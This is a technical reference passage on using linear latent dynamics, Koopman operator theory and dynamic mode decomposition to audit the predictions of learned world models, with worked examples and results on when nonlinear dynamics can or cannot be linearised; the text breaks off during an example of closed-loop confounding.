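# Linear latent dynamics and Koopman methods for auditing learned world models

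## World models, linear prediction and the Koopman operator

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, usually given the actions of an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program. Researchers build world models so that an agent can test a plan in the model before acting on it. Most of these models predict in a compressed internal code, a list of numbers that have no assigned meanings and that people cannot read directly. This makes it hard to find out what the agent expected to happen and why.

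Koopman operator theory, which dates from 1931, uses linear equations to describe nonlinear dynamical systems, meaning systems that change over time by a fixed rule. Linear equations are much easier to analyze than a neural network. Researchers now fit them to learned dynamics, or train models that are linear from the start. This may not make an agent's predictions easier to audit, because a linear model can be easy to read and still be wrong.

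### The parts of a world model

A world model has an encoder, a transition and one or more prediction heads. The encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image or a set of joint angles, into a latent state, a vector that represents the current situation. The transition maps the latent state and action at one step to the latent state at the next. The prediction heads are small networks that use the latent state to predict, for example, the expected reward or whether the current run of the task is about to end. Some models also have a decoder, a head that maps the latent state back to an observation, so a person can look at a predicted image.

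An open-loop rollout is a multi-step prediction made by repeatedly feeding the transition its own output, with no new observations. Some agents use rollouts to plan. At each decision, the agent rolls out many candidate action sequences, scores the predicted outcomes, carries out the first action or first few actions of the best sequence, and then plans again from what it observes. Other agents use rollouts to train a policy, a separate network that maps latent states to actions and afterwards acts on its own. Planners are easier to audit because an engineer can log the rollout that led to each action. A policy that acts without looking ahead leaves no such record, because its rollouts were used only during training.

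In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented DreamerV3, which trains a policy on 16-step rollouts of its world model. It handled more than 150 tasks with one configuration and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a planner with no decoder. Hansen and colleagues tested it on 104 continuous control tasks and trained a single agent of 317 million parameters on 80 tasks. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) also used planning in *LeWorldModel*, but they trained their model without rewards. Its encoder and transition were trained together from raw video frames and recorded actions. The model has 15 million parameters, and its planner searches for actions whose rollout ends near the latent state of a goal image.

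### Why a neural transition is hard to inspect

A logged latent rollout from one of these systems is a table of numbers with one row per step and unlabeled columns. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the lack of labels to deep networks spreading each feature of a scene across many latent variables, so that no single column gives a car's speed, for example.

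The rule that produces each row from the last is no easier to read. In LeWorldModel the transition is a six-layer transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) with about 10 million parameters, and the action enters at every layer. A ten-step rollout applies this network ten times, feeding each prediction into the next step, so the effect of the first action on the tenth state depends on the start state and the other nine actions. An auditor can therefore measure how much the first action contributed to the outcome only relative to a chosen comparison case. Prediction errors also accumulate as the rollout gets longer, as Maes and colleagues warn, so their planner carries out only the first part of each plan before replanning.

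Peper and colleagues call a world model physically interpretable if some mapping v takes latent states to the physical variables of the environment, and if advancing the latent state and then applying v gives the same result as applying v and then advancing the physical state. That is, v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)) for every latent state z, where dyn is the model's transition and dyn_phys is the true physical law.

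An audit needs something a little different. The working definition used here is this reference's own, and other authors may well draw the line elsewhere. A prediction is auditable if it meets four conditions:

- A person can read it in known quantities, such as a position, a speed or an energy.
- It splits into a contribution from the start state and a separate contribution from each action.
- Someone can check it against what really happens in the environment.
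- It comes with a horizon, a number of steps beyond which nobody should trust it.

The first condition overlaps with physical interpretability but is weaker. Peper and colleagues want the mapping to recover a full set of physical variables and to hold for every latent state, whereas an auditor may need only two or three quantities, in the situations the agent will meet. But their definition does not require a split by action or a horizon, and both matter a good deal for explaining why an agent acted as it did.

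### What a linear transition offers

Take the simplest transition with actions in it,

z' = Az + Bu,

where z is the latent state, u the action, z' the next latent state, and A and B are fixed matrices. Starting from z₀ and substituting each step into the next gives

z₁ = Az₀ + Bu₀

z₂ = A²z₀ + ABu₀ + Bu₁

z₃ = A³z₀ + A²Bu₀ + ABu₁ + Bu₂

and, after k steps,

zₖ = Aᵏz₀ + Aᵏ⁻¹Bu₀ + Aᵏ⁻²Bu₁ + … + Buₖ₋₁.

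The start state contributes only the first term. Each action contributes one term, which does not depend on the start state or any other action. Linear dynamics therefore meet the second condition of the definition exactly, which no neural transition of the usual kind does.

The split also applies to physical quantities if the readout is linear too. If a weighted sum of latent coordinates, c·z, gives the height of a robot's hand in metres, then c·Aᵏz₀ is the start state's contribution to the predicted height, and each action has its own contribution, also in metres. A nonlinear decoder mixes these terms, so the predicted height no longer splits into separate contributions.

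*Efficient Dynamics Modeling in Interactive Environments with Koopman Theory* (Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) encodes both the state and the action with neural networks and keeps only the step between latent states linear. Because each action is encoded separately, the actions' contributions still add up, but they need not be proportional to the actions, so a push of twice the force may not contribute twice as much. The paper also makes A diagonal, so each latent coordinate evolves independently of the others and all the steps of a rollout can be computed in parallel.

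The powers of A also determine how components of the latent state change over time. An eigenvector of A is a direction that A only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor per step. After ten steps, a component with eigenvalue 0.9 keeps about 35% of its size, one with eigenvalue 0.5 keeps about 0.1%, and one with eigenvalue 1.1 grows to 2.6 times its size. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe oscillation. Their absolute value gives the growth or decay per step, and their angle gives the frequency.

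If the encoder gets the start state wrong by e, then two rollouts with the same actions, one from the right start and one from the wrong start, differ by exactly Aᵏe after k steps, regardless of the state or the actions. With a nonlinear transition, the same error can die out in one region and grow rapidly in another. Aᵏe covers only the error in the start state. Errors in A and B add new error at every step, and their size can't be determined from the two matrices alone.

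Linearity therefore lets us split a prediction into separate contributions, but it provides only part of the horizon. It does not show what the latent coordinates represent or whether the predictions are true. Separate contributions do make the predictions easier to test, because an experimenter can vary one action at a time and compare the result with a single term.

### The Koopman operator

The objection to linear prediction is that the world is not linear. Objects collide, motors saturate, and a pendulum's period depends on how far it swings. Koopman's idea was to leave the system as it is and track functions of its state instead of the state itself.

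Let F be the rule that takes the state x of a system to the next state F(x). An observable is any function g of the state: the brightness of a pixel, the distance to a wall, the square of a speed. The name is a relic of quantum mechanics, and an observable need not be something that anyone can measure. The Koopman operator, written K, takes an observable to its value one step later:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

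K is linear for any F, however nonlinear. For two observables g and h and two numbers α and β,

K(αg + βh)(x) = αg(F(x)) + βh(F(x)) = α(Kg)(x) + β(Kh)(x).

The argument uses no property of F. It relies only on the fact that the sum of two readings, taken one step later, is the sum of the two later readings. *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (Brunton, Budišić and colleagues, 2021) describes the tradeoff, in which the dynamics become linear but an infinite-dimensional space of functions replaces the finite-dimensional state space.

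A one-variable system shows where the extra dimensions come from. Let the next value of x be 0.9x + 0.1x². Predicting it with a linear rule requires x² as a second coordinate. The next value of x² is (0.9x + 0.1x²)², which contains x³ and x⁴, so they are needed as coordinates too. The next value of x⁴ contains x⁸, and the list of powers grows without end.

Bernard Koopman proposed the operator in 1931. According to *Koopman Operator, Geometry, and Learning* (Mezić, 2020), the success of operators in quantum theory led him to treat classical mechanics the same way. His original work dealt only with Hamiltonian systems, the idealised mechanical systems that conserve energy, and in 1932 he and John von Neumann extended it. The operator was central to the proofs of the ergodic theorem, a foundation of statistical physics, but few people outside that field took it up. Mezić counts 100 citations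 of the 1931 paper between then and 1990, and attributes this largely to the success of Henri Poincaré's geometric approach to dynamics. Interest revived in the 1990s and 2000s. In 2005 Mezić introduced the decomposition into modes described below. Rowley, Mezić and colleagues later connected it to an algorithm that estimates modes from measured data, which made the theory usable on systems whose equations are unknown.

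The useful observables are the ones that behave most simply. A Koopman eigenfunction φ is an observable that each step only multiplies by a fixed number λ, its eigenvalue:

φ(F(x)) = λφ(x), and so after k steps the value is λᵏφ(x).

A frictionless mass on a spring has two familiar Koopman eigenfunctions. One is its energy, which never changes and so has eigenvalue 1. The other is a complex number that combines position and momentum, suitably scaled. It rotates through the same angle at each step, so its eigenvalue has absolute value 1. This complex number determines the whole state of the system, but energy does not, since many positions share one energy. In general, an eigenfunction can be perfectly predictable and still leave out what the auditor wants to know. The product of two eigenfunctions φ₁ and φ₂, with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, is also an eigenfunction, with eigenvalue λ₁λ₂, so a system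 with one interesting eigenfunction usually has infinitely many.

If an observable g is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions, its whole future follows at once:

g(xₖ) = v₁λ₁ᵏφ₁(x₀) + v₂λ₂ᵏφ₂(x₀) + …

Each term is a mode, a component of the prediction with its own frequency and rate of growth or decay. (Much of the literature uses "Koopman mode" only for the coefficients v₁, v₂ and so on.) Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026) point out in *Koopman operator theory* that the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions are properties of the system, while the coefficients depend on the observable. Two auditors who ask about different quantities in the same system will therefore find the same rates and frequencies but different coefficients. The sum may have infinitely many terms, and for chaotic systems it is incomplete.

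Computing with K requires a finite matrix, which can represent K exactly only on an invariant subspace. Such a subspace consists of all weighted sums of a finite list of observables, and advancing any of these sums one step with K gives another weighted sum of the same list. Any finite collection of eigenfunctions spans an invariant subspace, but a list chosen for convenience generally does not, and a matrix can then only approximate K.

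Adding functions to the list does not necessarily reduce the error. Mezić and colleagues show this on a small system in which x₁ is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and x₂ follows a nonlinear rule that involves x₁² and the sine of x₂. The list 1, x₁, x₁² is exactly invariant, so it has no error, but it contains nothing about x₂. Adding x₂ gives a worst-case relative error of 4.8% in one step. Adding x₂² as well raises the worst case to 82.3%, because the next value of x₂² lies largely outside the span of the list.

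Each coordinate of a world model's latent state is a function of the situation, so the encoder is a list of observables, and a linear transition is exact when those observables generate an invariant subspace. The eigenvalues describe the world if F is the environment, but if F is the neural transition of an existing agent, they describe the agent's predictions, including its mistakes. A linear model can therefore match the agent exactly even when the agent predicts the world badly, which is why checking against reality is a separate, third condition.

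### A two-variable example

One small system shows all of these pieces at work. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, discuss a family of such systems, which they credit to earlier work by Tu and colleagues. With numbers filled in, it reads

x₁' = 0.9x₁

x₂' = 0.5x₂ + 0.31x₁².

The squared term makes the system nonlinear. Now add x₁² as a third coordinate. Its next value is (0.9x₁)² = 0.81x₁², a multiple of itself, so here the list closes after one addition. In the coordinates (x₁, x₂, x₁²) the rule is exactly linear, with the matrix

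| | x₁ | x₂ | x₁² |
|---|---|---|---|
| next x₁ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| next x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| next x₁² | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

The table shows two eigenfunctions, x₁ with eigenvalue 0.9 and x₁² with eigenvalue 0.81, which equals 0.9² as the product rule requires. A third is x₂ − x₁². Its next value is 0.5x₂ + 0.31x₁² − 0.81x₁² = 0.5(x₂ − x₁²), so its eigenvalue is 0.5. It measures how far the system is from the curve x₂ = x₁², and that distance halves at each step. The full Koopman operator has many more eigenfunctions, such as x₁³ with eigenvalue 0.729, but predicting x₁ and x₂ requires only these three.

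To predict x₂, write it as (x₂ − x₁²) + x₁². From the start x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, the first part equals 2 and the second equals 1, so after k steps

x₂ = 2(0.5ᵏ) + 0.81ᵏ.

| Step | Fast mode, 2(0.5ᵏ) | Slow mode, 0.81ᵏ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.810 | 1.810 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.656 | 1.156 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.430 | 0.555 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.122 | 0.124 |

At the start, the fast mode makes up two thirds of x₂. By the second step the slow mode is larger, and by the tenth it accounts for more than 98% of the value. An auditor who wants to know why x₂ is still about 0.124 after ten steps can trace it almost entirely to the initial value of x₁ rather than that of x₂.

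Ordinary linearization instead drops the squared term near the resting point x₁ = x₂ = 0. This removes the slow mode from x₂, so the approximation predicts x₂ = 3(0.5¹⁰), or about 0.003, which is about 42 times too small.

Actions are easy to include if they are added to x₂. With x₂' = 0.5x₂ + 0.31x₁² + u, the system keeps the form z' = Az + Bu. A push of size 1 at the first step adds 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, to x₂ at step ten, while the same push at the tenth step adds 1. Both figures are the same for any starting state.

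If the action pushes on x₁ instead, so that x₁' = 0.9x₁ + u, the additive split fails. The next value of x₁² is then 0.81x₁² + 1.8x₁u + u², and the middle term multiplies the state by the action. Brunton and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in the continuous-time version of the system. From x₁ = 1, a push of 0.1 at the first step raises x₂ at the second step by 0.059. From x₁ = −1, the same push lowers it by 0.053. No fixed matrix B can give the same action opposite effects. With a constant added as another coordinate, the rule is still linear in the state for each fixed action, but the matrix now depends on the action. When the change in the matrix is proportional to the action, the rule is a bilinear transition. Here the u² term makes the change not quite proportional, though the deviation is slight for small pushes. With or without that term, an auditor can attribute an effect to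 an action only by also specifying the state in which the agent took it.

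## Checking whether the dynamics can be made linear at all

The two-variable system above became exactly linear after one coordinate was added, but many systems never become exactly linear, however many coordinates one adds. An auditor should check for this before fitting anything, because a fitting procedure returns a matrix for any data, and that matrix has eigenvalues and modes whether or not an exact linear description exists.

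For robots, the most common obstacle to making the dynamics linear is probably that the system can settle into more than one end state. A ball on a ridge can roll off to the left or the right, and a peg can drop into its hole or jam beside it.

### The collapse theorem

A trajectory's limit set is the set of states that it approaches in the long run, such as a resting point or a repeating cycle. The basin of a limit set consists of all the starts that lead to it. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, studied continuous maps that turn a system with several limit sets into a finite-dimensional linear one. Their theorem has three further conditions:

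- The region of states is connected, and trajectories that start in it stay in it.
- No trajectory runs off to infinity or heads for a point that the region leaves out.
- The limit sets are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Under these conditions, every such map sends all the limit sets to the same image. If any limit set is a resting point, that image is a single point, so the map also sends every point of a limit cycle to it.

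The proof uses basins, the sets of starting states whose trajectories approach the same limit set. In a linear system, the gap between two bounded trajectories never exceeds a fixed multiple of the initial gap. If a sequence of starting states in one basin converges to a state s, the trajectory from s therefore stays close to theirs and approaches the same limit set, so each basin contains its own boundary. The original region is connected and the map into the linear system is continuous, so the region's image is also connected. The linear system's basins divide this image into countably many pieces that do not overlap and that each contain their own boundary. By a theorem that Sierpiński published in 1918, this is possible only if there is a single piece, so the whole image lies in one basin and shares one limit set.

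Liu and colleagues study continuous-time systems without actions, but the same argument holds for discrete steps. It also applies to a world model whenever the agent holds its action fixed, for instance after a robot lets go of an object.

### Three resting points on a line

One of their examples has a single variable:

dx/dt = x − x³.

The resting points are −1, 0 and 1. Every positive start leads to 1 and every negative start to −1, while 0 is the ridge between them. Let y = 1/x² − 1. Then

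dy/dt = −2x⁻³(x − x³) = −2y,

which is exactly linear. The starts x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 both give y = 3. One time unit later y has fallen to 0.406, which corresponds to x = 0.843 or x = −0.843. The linear coordinate predicts the distance from zero perfectly and contains no information about the side. It also becomes infinite at x = 0.

The sign of x would supply the missing information. It is constant along each trajectory, so it is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1, but it is discontinuous at x = 0.

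No continuous eigenfunction φ can replace it. The state does not change at a resting point, so φ = λφ there, and φ must be zero unless λ = 1. If λ = 1, φ is constant along each trajectory, so by continuity it has the same value everywhere from −1 to 1, including the three resting points −1, 0 and 1. If λ ≠ 1, φ is zero at all three resting points, so a trajectory that leaves the neighborhood of 0 and approaches 1 or −1 must begin and end with φ close to zero. Because each step multiplies φ by the same λ, this is possible only if φ is zero along the whole trajectory. Every continuous eigenfunction is therefore constant between −1 and 1 and gives an auditor no information there.

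### What the collapse means for an audit

Suppose an object on a ridge can settle on the left or on the right, and a world model has a continuous encoder and an exactly linear transition. If the conditions hold, the encoder gives both endings the same latent state. No decoder or probe can then tell which side the object settled on, because its input is the same in both cases. A planner that compares rollouts with the latent state of a goal image, as LeWorldModel's does, would score the wrong ending as highly as the correct one.

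Ordinary neural encoders are continuous, but trained transitions are never exact. Liu and colleagues address this inexactness with a second theorem. For any continuous map that keeps two limit sets apart, no matrix fits the map's one-step data without error once the sampling interval is short enough and the samples cover the region densely enough. As sampling becomes denser, the only continuous maps that still fit perfectly are those that merge the limit sets.

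This result applies only to perfect fits. A model with some error can keep left and right apart, and training it to reconstruct images strongly favors doing so. Liu and colleagues leave open how large the resulting error is. A latent state that clearly separates the two endings is therefore evidence that the linear transition is inexact somewhere, most likely near the boundary between the basins.

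### Systems that do become linear

Nonlinear behavior alone is no obstacle. Linear systems have no isolated cycles that attract their surroundings, yet Liu and colleagues give a two-variable system that has one and still becomes exactly linear:

dx₁/dt = x₁ − x₂ − x₁(x₁² + x₂²)

dx₂/dt = x₁ + x₂ − x₂(x₁² + x₂²).

Every start except the origin spirals onto the circle of radius 1. With r for the distance from the origin, the three new coordinates are

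u = x₁/r, v = x₂/r, w = 1/r² − 1,

and they obey

du/dt = −v, dv/dt = u, dw/dt = −2w.

The pair (u, v) gives the direction from the origin and turns at a constant rate. The third coordinate measures how far the state is from the circle and shrinks to about 14% of its size in each time unit. It is the same function of r as y was of x in the previous example, because r and x obey the same equation. Unlike a line without zero, a plane without its origin is connected. Putting the origin back adds a second limit set, and the exact linear description no longer holds.

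Kvalheim and Arathoon (2023), in *Linearizability of flows by embeddings*, prove more generally that if every trajectory converges to one stable resting point, some continuous one-to-one map into a finite-dimensional linear system exists. The result extends to cycles only if each trajectory also synchronizes with some point moving around the cycle. In their counterexample, dr/dt = −(r − 1)³ and the angle advances at rate r. Trajectories approach the circle r = 1 so slowly that their lead over any point moving around it grows without limit, so no such map exists.

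### The dispute over multiple resting points

For years, papers on Koopman methods repeated the simpler rule that a system with several isolated resting points cannot have a one-to-one linear description. Liu and colleagues trace it to a 2013 numerical example in which Mauroy and Mezić found that a learned map became singular at one of two resting points. Williams and colleagues then advised fitting within one basin at a time. Brunton and colleagues made the general claim that such a description is impossible, in the paper that discusses the two-variable example above. In 2019, Bakker, Nowak and Rosenthal found a discontinuous one-to-one map for a system with three resting points, and conjectured that such maps may exist but must jump at basin boundaries.

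Kvalheim and Arathoon refuted the general claim with a spinning sphere. The poles stay still, every other point moves around its circle of latitude, and the motion is a linear rotation of three-dimensional space. The theorem of Liu and colleagues does not apply because each circle of latitude is a separate limit set, and there are uncountably many of them.

Arathoon and Kvalheim then found a counterexample in the plane, which *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria* (2023) builds inside a three-dimensional linear system. The linear system's trajectories stay at a fixed height, and at each height most of them sweep past a central resting point. The construction takes the horizontal planes at heights 0 and 1, cuts a quadrant out of each, and joins the openings with a curved sheet of trajectories that avoids the resting points at the heights in between.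 The result is a bent plane with exactly two resting points. Height is constant along each trajectory, so it is a smooth eigenfunction that tells the two points apart. The theorem does not cover this system because some of its trajectories run off to infinity.

Neither counterexample covers the object on the ridge. Its endings are stable, and Kvalheim and Arathoon show that a second stable ending rules out any continuous one-to-one map to a linear system on a connected region. Such a map would have to grow without bound towards the edge of each basin, as y does near x = 0. The old claim is false in general, but it gives the right answer for most of the cases an auditor cares about. The main exception is a system with a continuum of endings. For example, a block sliding to rest under viscous drag can stop anywhere on a table, and its equations of motion are already linear.

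### Chaos, contacts and hidden variables

A system with a single limit set can still be hard to describe linearly. Mezić and colleagues distinguish the Koopman operator's point spectrum (its eigenvalues) from its continuous spectrum, which has no ordinary eigenfunctions and captures chaotic behavior. Many systems have no continuous spectrum. *KoopGen* (Su, Shu and colleagues, 2026) states that when the continuous spectrum plays a large part, useful finite-dimensional invariant subspaces generally do not exist.

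A frictionless pendulum also has a continuous spectrum, even though it isn't chaotic, because its frequency depends on its energy. A pendulum released at a very small angle completes ten swings in the time an identical one released at 90 degrees completes about eight and a half, so the two end up on opposite sides. Release angles in between give every frequency in between, so no finite list of frequencies covers them all.

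Some systems have both discrete and continuous spectra. In a chaotic cavity flow, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024), in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, separated the regular components, which had eigenvalues, from the mixing components, which had none. An auditor could report the regular part and mark the rest as unexplained.

Contacts cause a different problem. Suppose friction reduces a sliding block's speed by a fixed amount at each step until the block stops. A mode with a nonzero eigenvalue never reaches exactly zero, so only eigenvalue 0 can describe an exact stop. An n × n matrix that brings a component to exactly zero does so within n steps. If the block can take 200 steps to stop, an exact linear model that distinguishes all its speeds therefore needs at least 200 latent coordinates.

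Impacts add discontinuities to the dynamics. A ball that hits the floor just before a time step ends finishes the step moving up, while one that would hit just afterwards finishes it moving down. The two starting states are almost identical, so a continuous encoder and an exact linear transition map them to almost the same latent state at the end of the step. A continuous readout therefore can't give the right velocity for both.

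Partial observation is a problem for nonlinear models too. A single image of a pendulum at its lowest point does not show which way it is moving, so no function of that image can predict the next one. Including earlier observations in the model's input often fixes this. For a mass on a spring whose phase advances by θ per step, the next position is x<sub>t+1</sub> = 2cos(θ)x<sub>t</sub> − x<sub>t−1</sub>, which is exactly linear in the last two positions.

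### Ways round, and what they cost

An auditor who finds one of these obstacles can still use linear tools, but most fixes move part of the prediction out of the readable matrix.

A separate linear operator can be fitted to each basin, where there is only one ending and so no distinct endings to merge. *Learn Locally, Extend Globally* (Netto, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a two-variable model of a generator connected to a large power grid. It estimates eigenfunctions from data near the stable resting point and checks them against the model's equations on a grid of states. This certified up to 66% of the basin, and following trajectories into a certified region then extended an eigenfunction to the whole basin. Checking a grid of states would be infeasible in hundreds of dimensions.

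The larger problem is that something has to choose the operator. *Data-Driven Operator Theoretic Methods for Global Phase Space Learning* (2019) describes how to combine a left-hand and a right-hand operator into one, but it assumes the two regions are already known. For the object on the ridge, choosing the region means making the same prediction that the auditor wanted explained.

A discontinuous encoder can label the basins by jumping at the boundary, and the label is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. Berger and Jungers (2026), in *Data-driven Koopman mode approximation*, tried to learn such functions for the Duffing oscillator, which has friction and two stable resting points. They measured how far each normalized mode was from obeying its own equation after one step. With polynomials, the second mode had an error of 0.58 whether the maximum degree was 3 or 6. Two modes learned by small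 neural networks had errors of 0.10 and 0.057. Because the networks are continuous, they replace the jump with a steep slope, and predictions for starting points on that slope are unreliable. The encoder, which nobody can read, also determines where the object will end up, and the linear part only carries that label forward unchanged.

**An operator that varies with the state.** In 2018 Lusch, Kutz and Brunton trained a network to predict the eigenvalues from the current latent state, so that a pendulum's frequency could change with its energy. Su and colleagues report that this worked well on the pendulum and on the three-variable Lorenz system, but deteriorated on high-dimensional chaos. Their own model, KoopGen, advances the latent state by

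z' = K(z)z,

where K(z) is the exponential of a weighted mixture of learned matrices. Some of the matrices only rotate the latent state, which represents conservative motion. The others only stretch or shrink it. A gating network sets the weights from z.

Su and colleagues trained and tested KoopGen on simulated data from four systems, none of which had actions. Each rollout lasted 50 steps. The two hardest systems were the Lorenz-96 system with 36 variables and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaos in space and time. KoopGen had lower errors than the 2018 method and a fixed-matrix model on all four systems. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the other two models' predictions deteriorated quickly after about 30 steps.

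The auditor gains a log of which matrices were active at each step. On the pendulum this log was readable, with one rotation dominant near the turning points and another near the bottom of the swing. But K depends on the whole history of the rollout, so the prediction no longer splits into separate contributions from the start state and the actions, and the formula Aᵏe no longer gives the effect of an error in the start state. The form K(z)z also restricts the model very little, since any smooth transition that maps zero to zero can be written that way. Any readability KoopGen has comes from the small set of matrices and the constraints on them.

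The collapse theorem is about where trajectories end up, so a linear model can still keep left and right apart over a short horizon. Near zero, dx/dt = x − x³ is close to dx/dt = x. From x = 0.01, this linear rule predicts 0.201 after three time units, and the true value is 0.197. After five, it predicts 1.48, but the true value is 0.83. The predicted sign is correct throughout, but the prediction never settles as the object comes to rest.

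Colbrook and colleagues give a general error bound for approximate eigenfunctions. If one step violates the eigenfunction equation by at most ε, and the Koopman operator does not enlarge observables, the error after n steps grows roughly in proportion to nε. Unlike the other remedies, this one keeps the fixed matrix and its advantages, but the auditor can no longer make any claim about the final outcome.

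### Signs that a global linear model will fail

No checklist can determine for every system whether its dynamics can be made linear. Colbrook and colleagues construct smooth systems for which no algorithm can reliably learn a finite-dimensional linear representation, even from unlimited data. But an auditor can use ordinary recordings to look for the common obstacles. These checks are worth running in the agent's own model as well as in the environment, because the agent may predict endings that do not exist in reality.

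- **Separate final states.** Start many runs from varied states, hold the action fixed and wait for the motion to settle. Two or more clusters that each attract nearby states rule out an exact, continuous, one-to-one linear model.
- **A period that changes with amplitude.** Compare small and large oscillations of the same object. A steady drift in frequency points to a continuous spectrum.
- **A broad power spectrum.** Colbrook, Drmač and Horning (2025), in *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning*, treat the smoothed power spectrum of a variable as a smoothed picture of the Koopman spectrum. Sharp peaks suggest eigenvalues. A broad band that remains as the recording gets longer suggests chaos, though sensor noise can look similar.
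- **Fast separation within bounds.** If almost identical starts separate exponentially while every run stays bounded, no fixed matrix can reproduce both facts over a long rollout.
- **Exact stops and sudden jumps.** Look for speeds that reach zero in a finite number of steps and for velocities that reverse between two samples.
- **One observation with several successors.** Find pairs of nearly identical observations, with the same action, that lead to different next observations. If adding a few earlier frames removes the difference, the encoder needs a history. If it does not, the environment is random or something important is still out of view.

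## Fitting a linear operator to an agent that already exists

A developer can build in a linear transition during training, but an auditor usually has to work with a neural network that someone else has already trained. The auditor can instead record the agent and find the matrix that best reproduces the recording. This is ordinary least squares and takes a few lines of code. It is harder to decide what to record and to work out what the matrix is evidence of.

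### From recordings to modes

Peter Schmid and Joern Sesterhenn introduced the basic method, dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), in 2008 to extract patterns from fluid flows. It has five steps:

1. Collect trajectories at equal time intervals. Each recorded state becomes a column of a matrix X, and the state one step later becomes the same column of a second matrix Y. The columns can come from many runs, as long as no pair joins the end of one run to the start of another.
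2. Choose coordinates. The columns can hold raw states such as joint angles, the latent states of a world model, delay coordinates (the current state stacked with several earlier ones) or the values of a chosen list of functions.
3. Solve the least-squares problem. The matrix K that brings KX as close as possible to Y is K = YX⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. If several matrices fit equally well, this formula returns the one whose squared entries have the smallest sum.
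4. Truncate the rank. The singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ lists the directions in which the data vary, from largest to smallest. Keeping only the first r of them gives a small matrix K̃ = UᵣᵀYVᵣΣᵣ⁻¹, which advances r coordinates instead of all of them.
5. Read off the eigenvalues and modes. Each eigenvalue of K̃ has an eigenvector w, which gives the matching pattern in the original coordinates, YVᵣΣᵣ⁻¹w.

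Large states make truncation unavoidable. In *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014) simulated a system on a grid of 128 × 128 points. A full matrix for its 16,384 values would have about 268 million entries, but only five spatial patterns were active, so a very small matrix was enough. Truncation also removes noise, but it can discard a weak direction that matters, such as the reading from a contact sensor that barely affects the total variance but shows whether a robot has dropped a cup.

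DMD on raw states can use only linear functions of the state. *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator* (Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley, 2014) introduced extended DMD, which applies the same regression to a dictionary, a list of functions such as squares, products and sines of the state. It requires pairs of snapshots and the dictionary, but not the equations of motion. If the system is random, the regression estimates the expected next value of each function. *Closed-loop Koopman operator approximation* (Dahdah and Forbes, 2023) gives the equivalent formula K = GH⁺, where G = YXᵀ/q and H = XXᵀ/q for q snapshot pairs, and X and Y hold the dictionary values at the first and second snapshots of each pair. The sizes of G and H don't depend on the length of the recording, so with 100 functions and a million pairs, both are 100 × 100.

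Plain DMD has no term for actions, so it mixes their effects into K. DMD with control, which Proctor and colleagues introduced, stacks each recorded action under the state in which the agent took it and fits z' ≈ Az + Bu, estimating A and B in one regression. Truncation requires two singular value decompositions, one of the stacked data and one of Y, because the directions in the stacked data mix states with actions and cannot serve as coordinates for the state alone.

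### What a missing function does to the fit

The two-variable system from the first section, x₁' = 0.9x₁ and x₂' = 0.5x₂ + 0.31x₁², shows how much the fit depends on the dictionary. With the dictionary x₁, x₂ and x₁², four noise-free snapshots from the run starting at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 are enough to recover the 3 × 3 matrix exactly, including its eigenvalues 0.9, 0.81 and 0.5.

Now leave out x₁². A noise-free run of 50 steps from the same start gives

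x₂' ≈ 0.574x₂ + 0.115x₁.

The equation for x₁ is still correct, so the fitted eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.574. The fit misses the slow mode with eigenvalue 0.81, makes the fast mode decay too slowly, and adds a linear effect of x₁ on x₂ that the real system does not have. On the training run, the fit is still close, predicting x₂ = 0.133 after ten steps when the true value is 0.124. Starting from x₁ = −1, x₂ = 3, the true value is again 0.124, because x₂ depends on x₁ only through its square, but the fit predicts −0.110.

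Adding a second run from x₁ = −1 removes the false x₁ term. The regression then returns x₂' ≈ 0.630x₂, and the ten-step prediction drops to 0.029 from either start. More data would not help, since no linear function of x₁ and x₂ equals x₁². An auditor who doesn't know the equations can still find signs of a problem by refitting on different subsets of the runs. Here the second eigenvalue changes from 0.574 to 0.630, whereas with the full dictionary it would not change. Residual tests, covered in a later section, check each eigenvalue more directly.

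### Three different things to fit

An auditor can run this regression on three kinds of recording, which support different conclusions.

| Recording | One step is | The fit is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions of the agent in its environment | One step of real time | How policy and environment behave together, in the situations the policy reaches |
| Inputs and outputs of the world model's transition | One predicted step | What the agent expects to happen |
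| Activations inside a network | A time step, a token or a layer | How the network processes its input |

A fit to behavior contains no information about what the agent predicted. A robot whose world model is badly wrong about friction may still behave well because it replans often, and the fit would look normal. The method even works on agents that have no world model.

The transition is the natural part of a world model to fit for an audit, and the data are easy to get. The auditor can feed any latent state and action into the network and record the next latent state, without sensor noise and as often as necessary. The main restriction is that the latent states should be ones that the encoder or the model's own rollouts produce. Training never constrained the network on other states, so its outputs for them mean little.

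### Closed-loop confounding

Recordings of behavior can have a flaw that no amount of data repairs. Take an unstable system and a policy that stabilizes it:

x' = 1.1x + u, with u = −0.3x.

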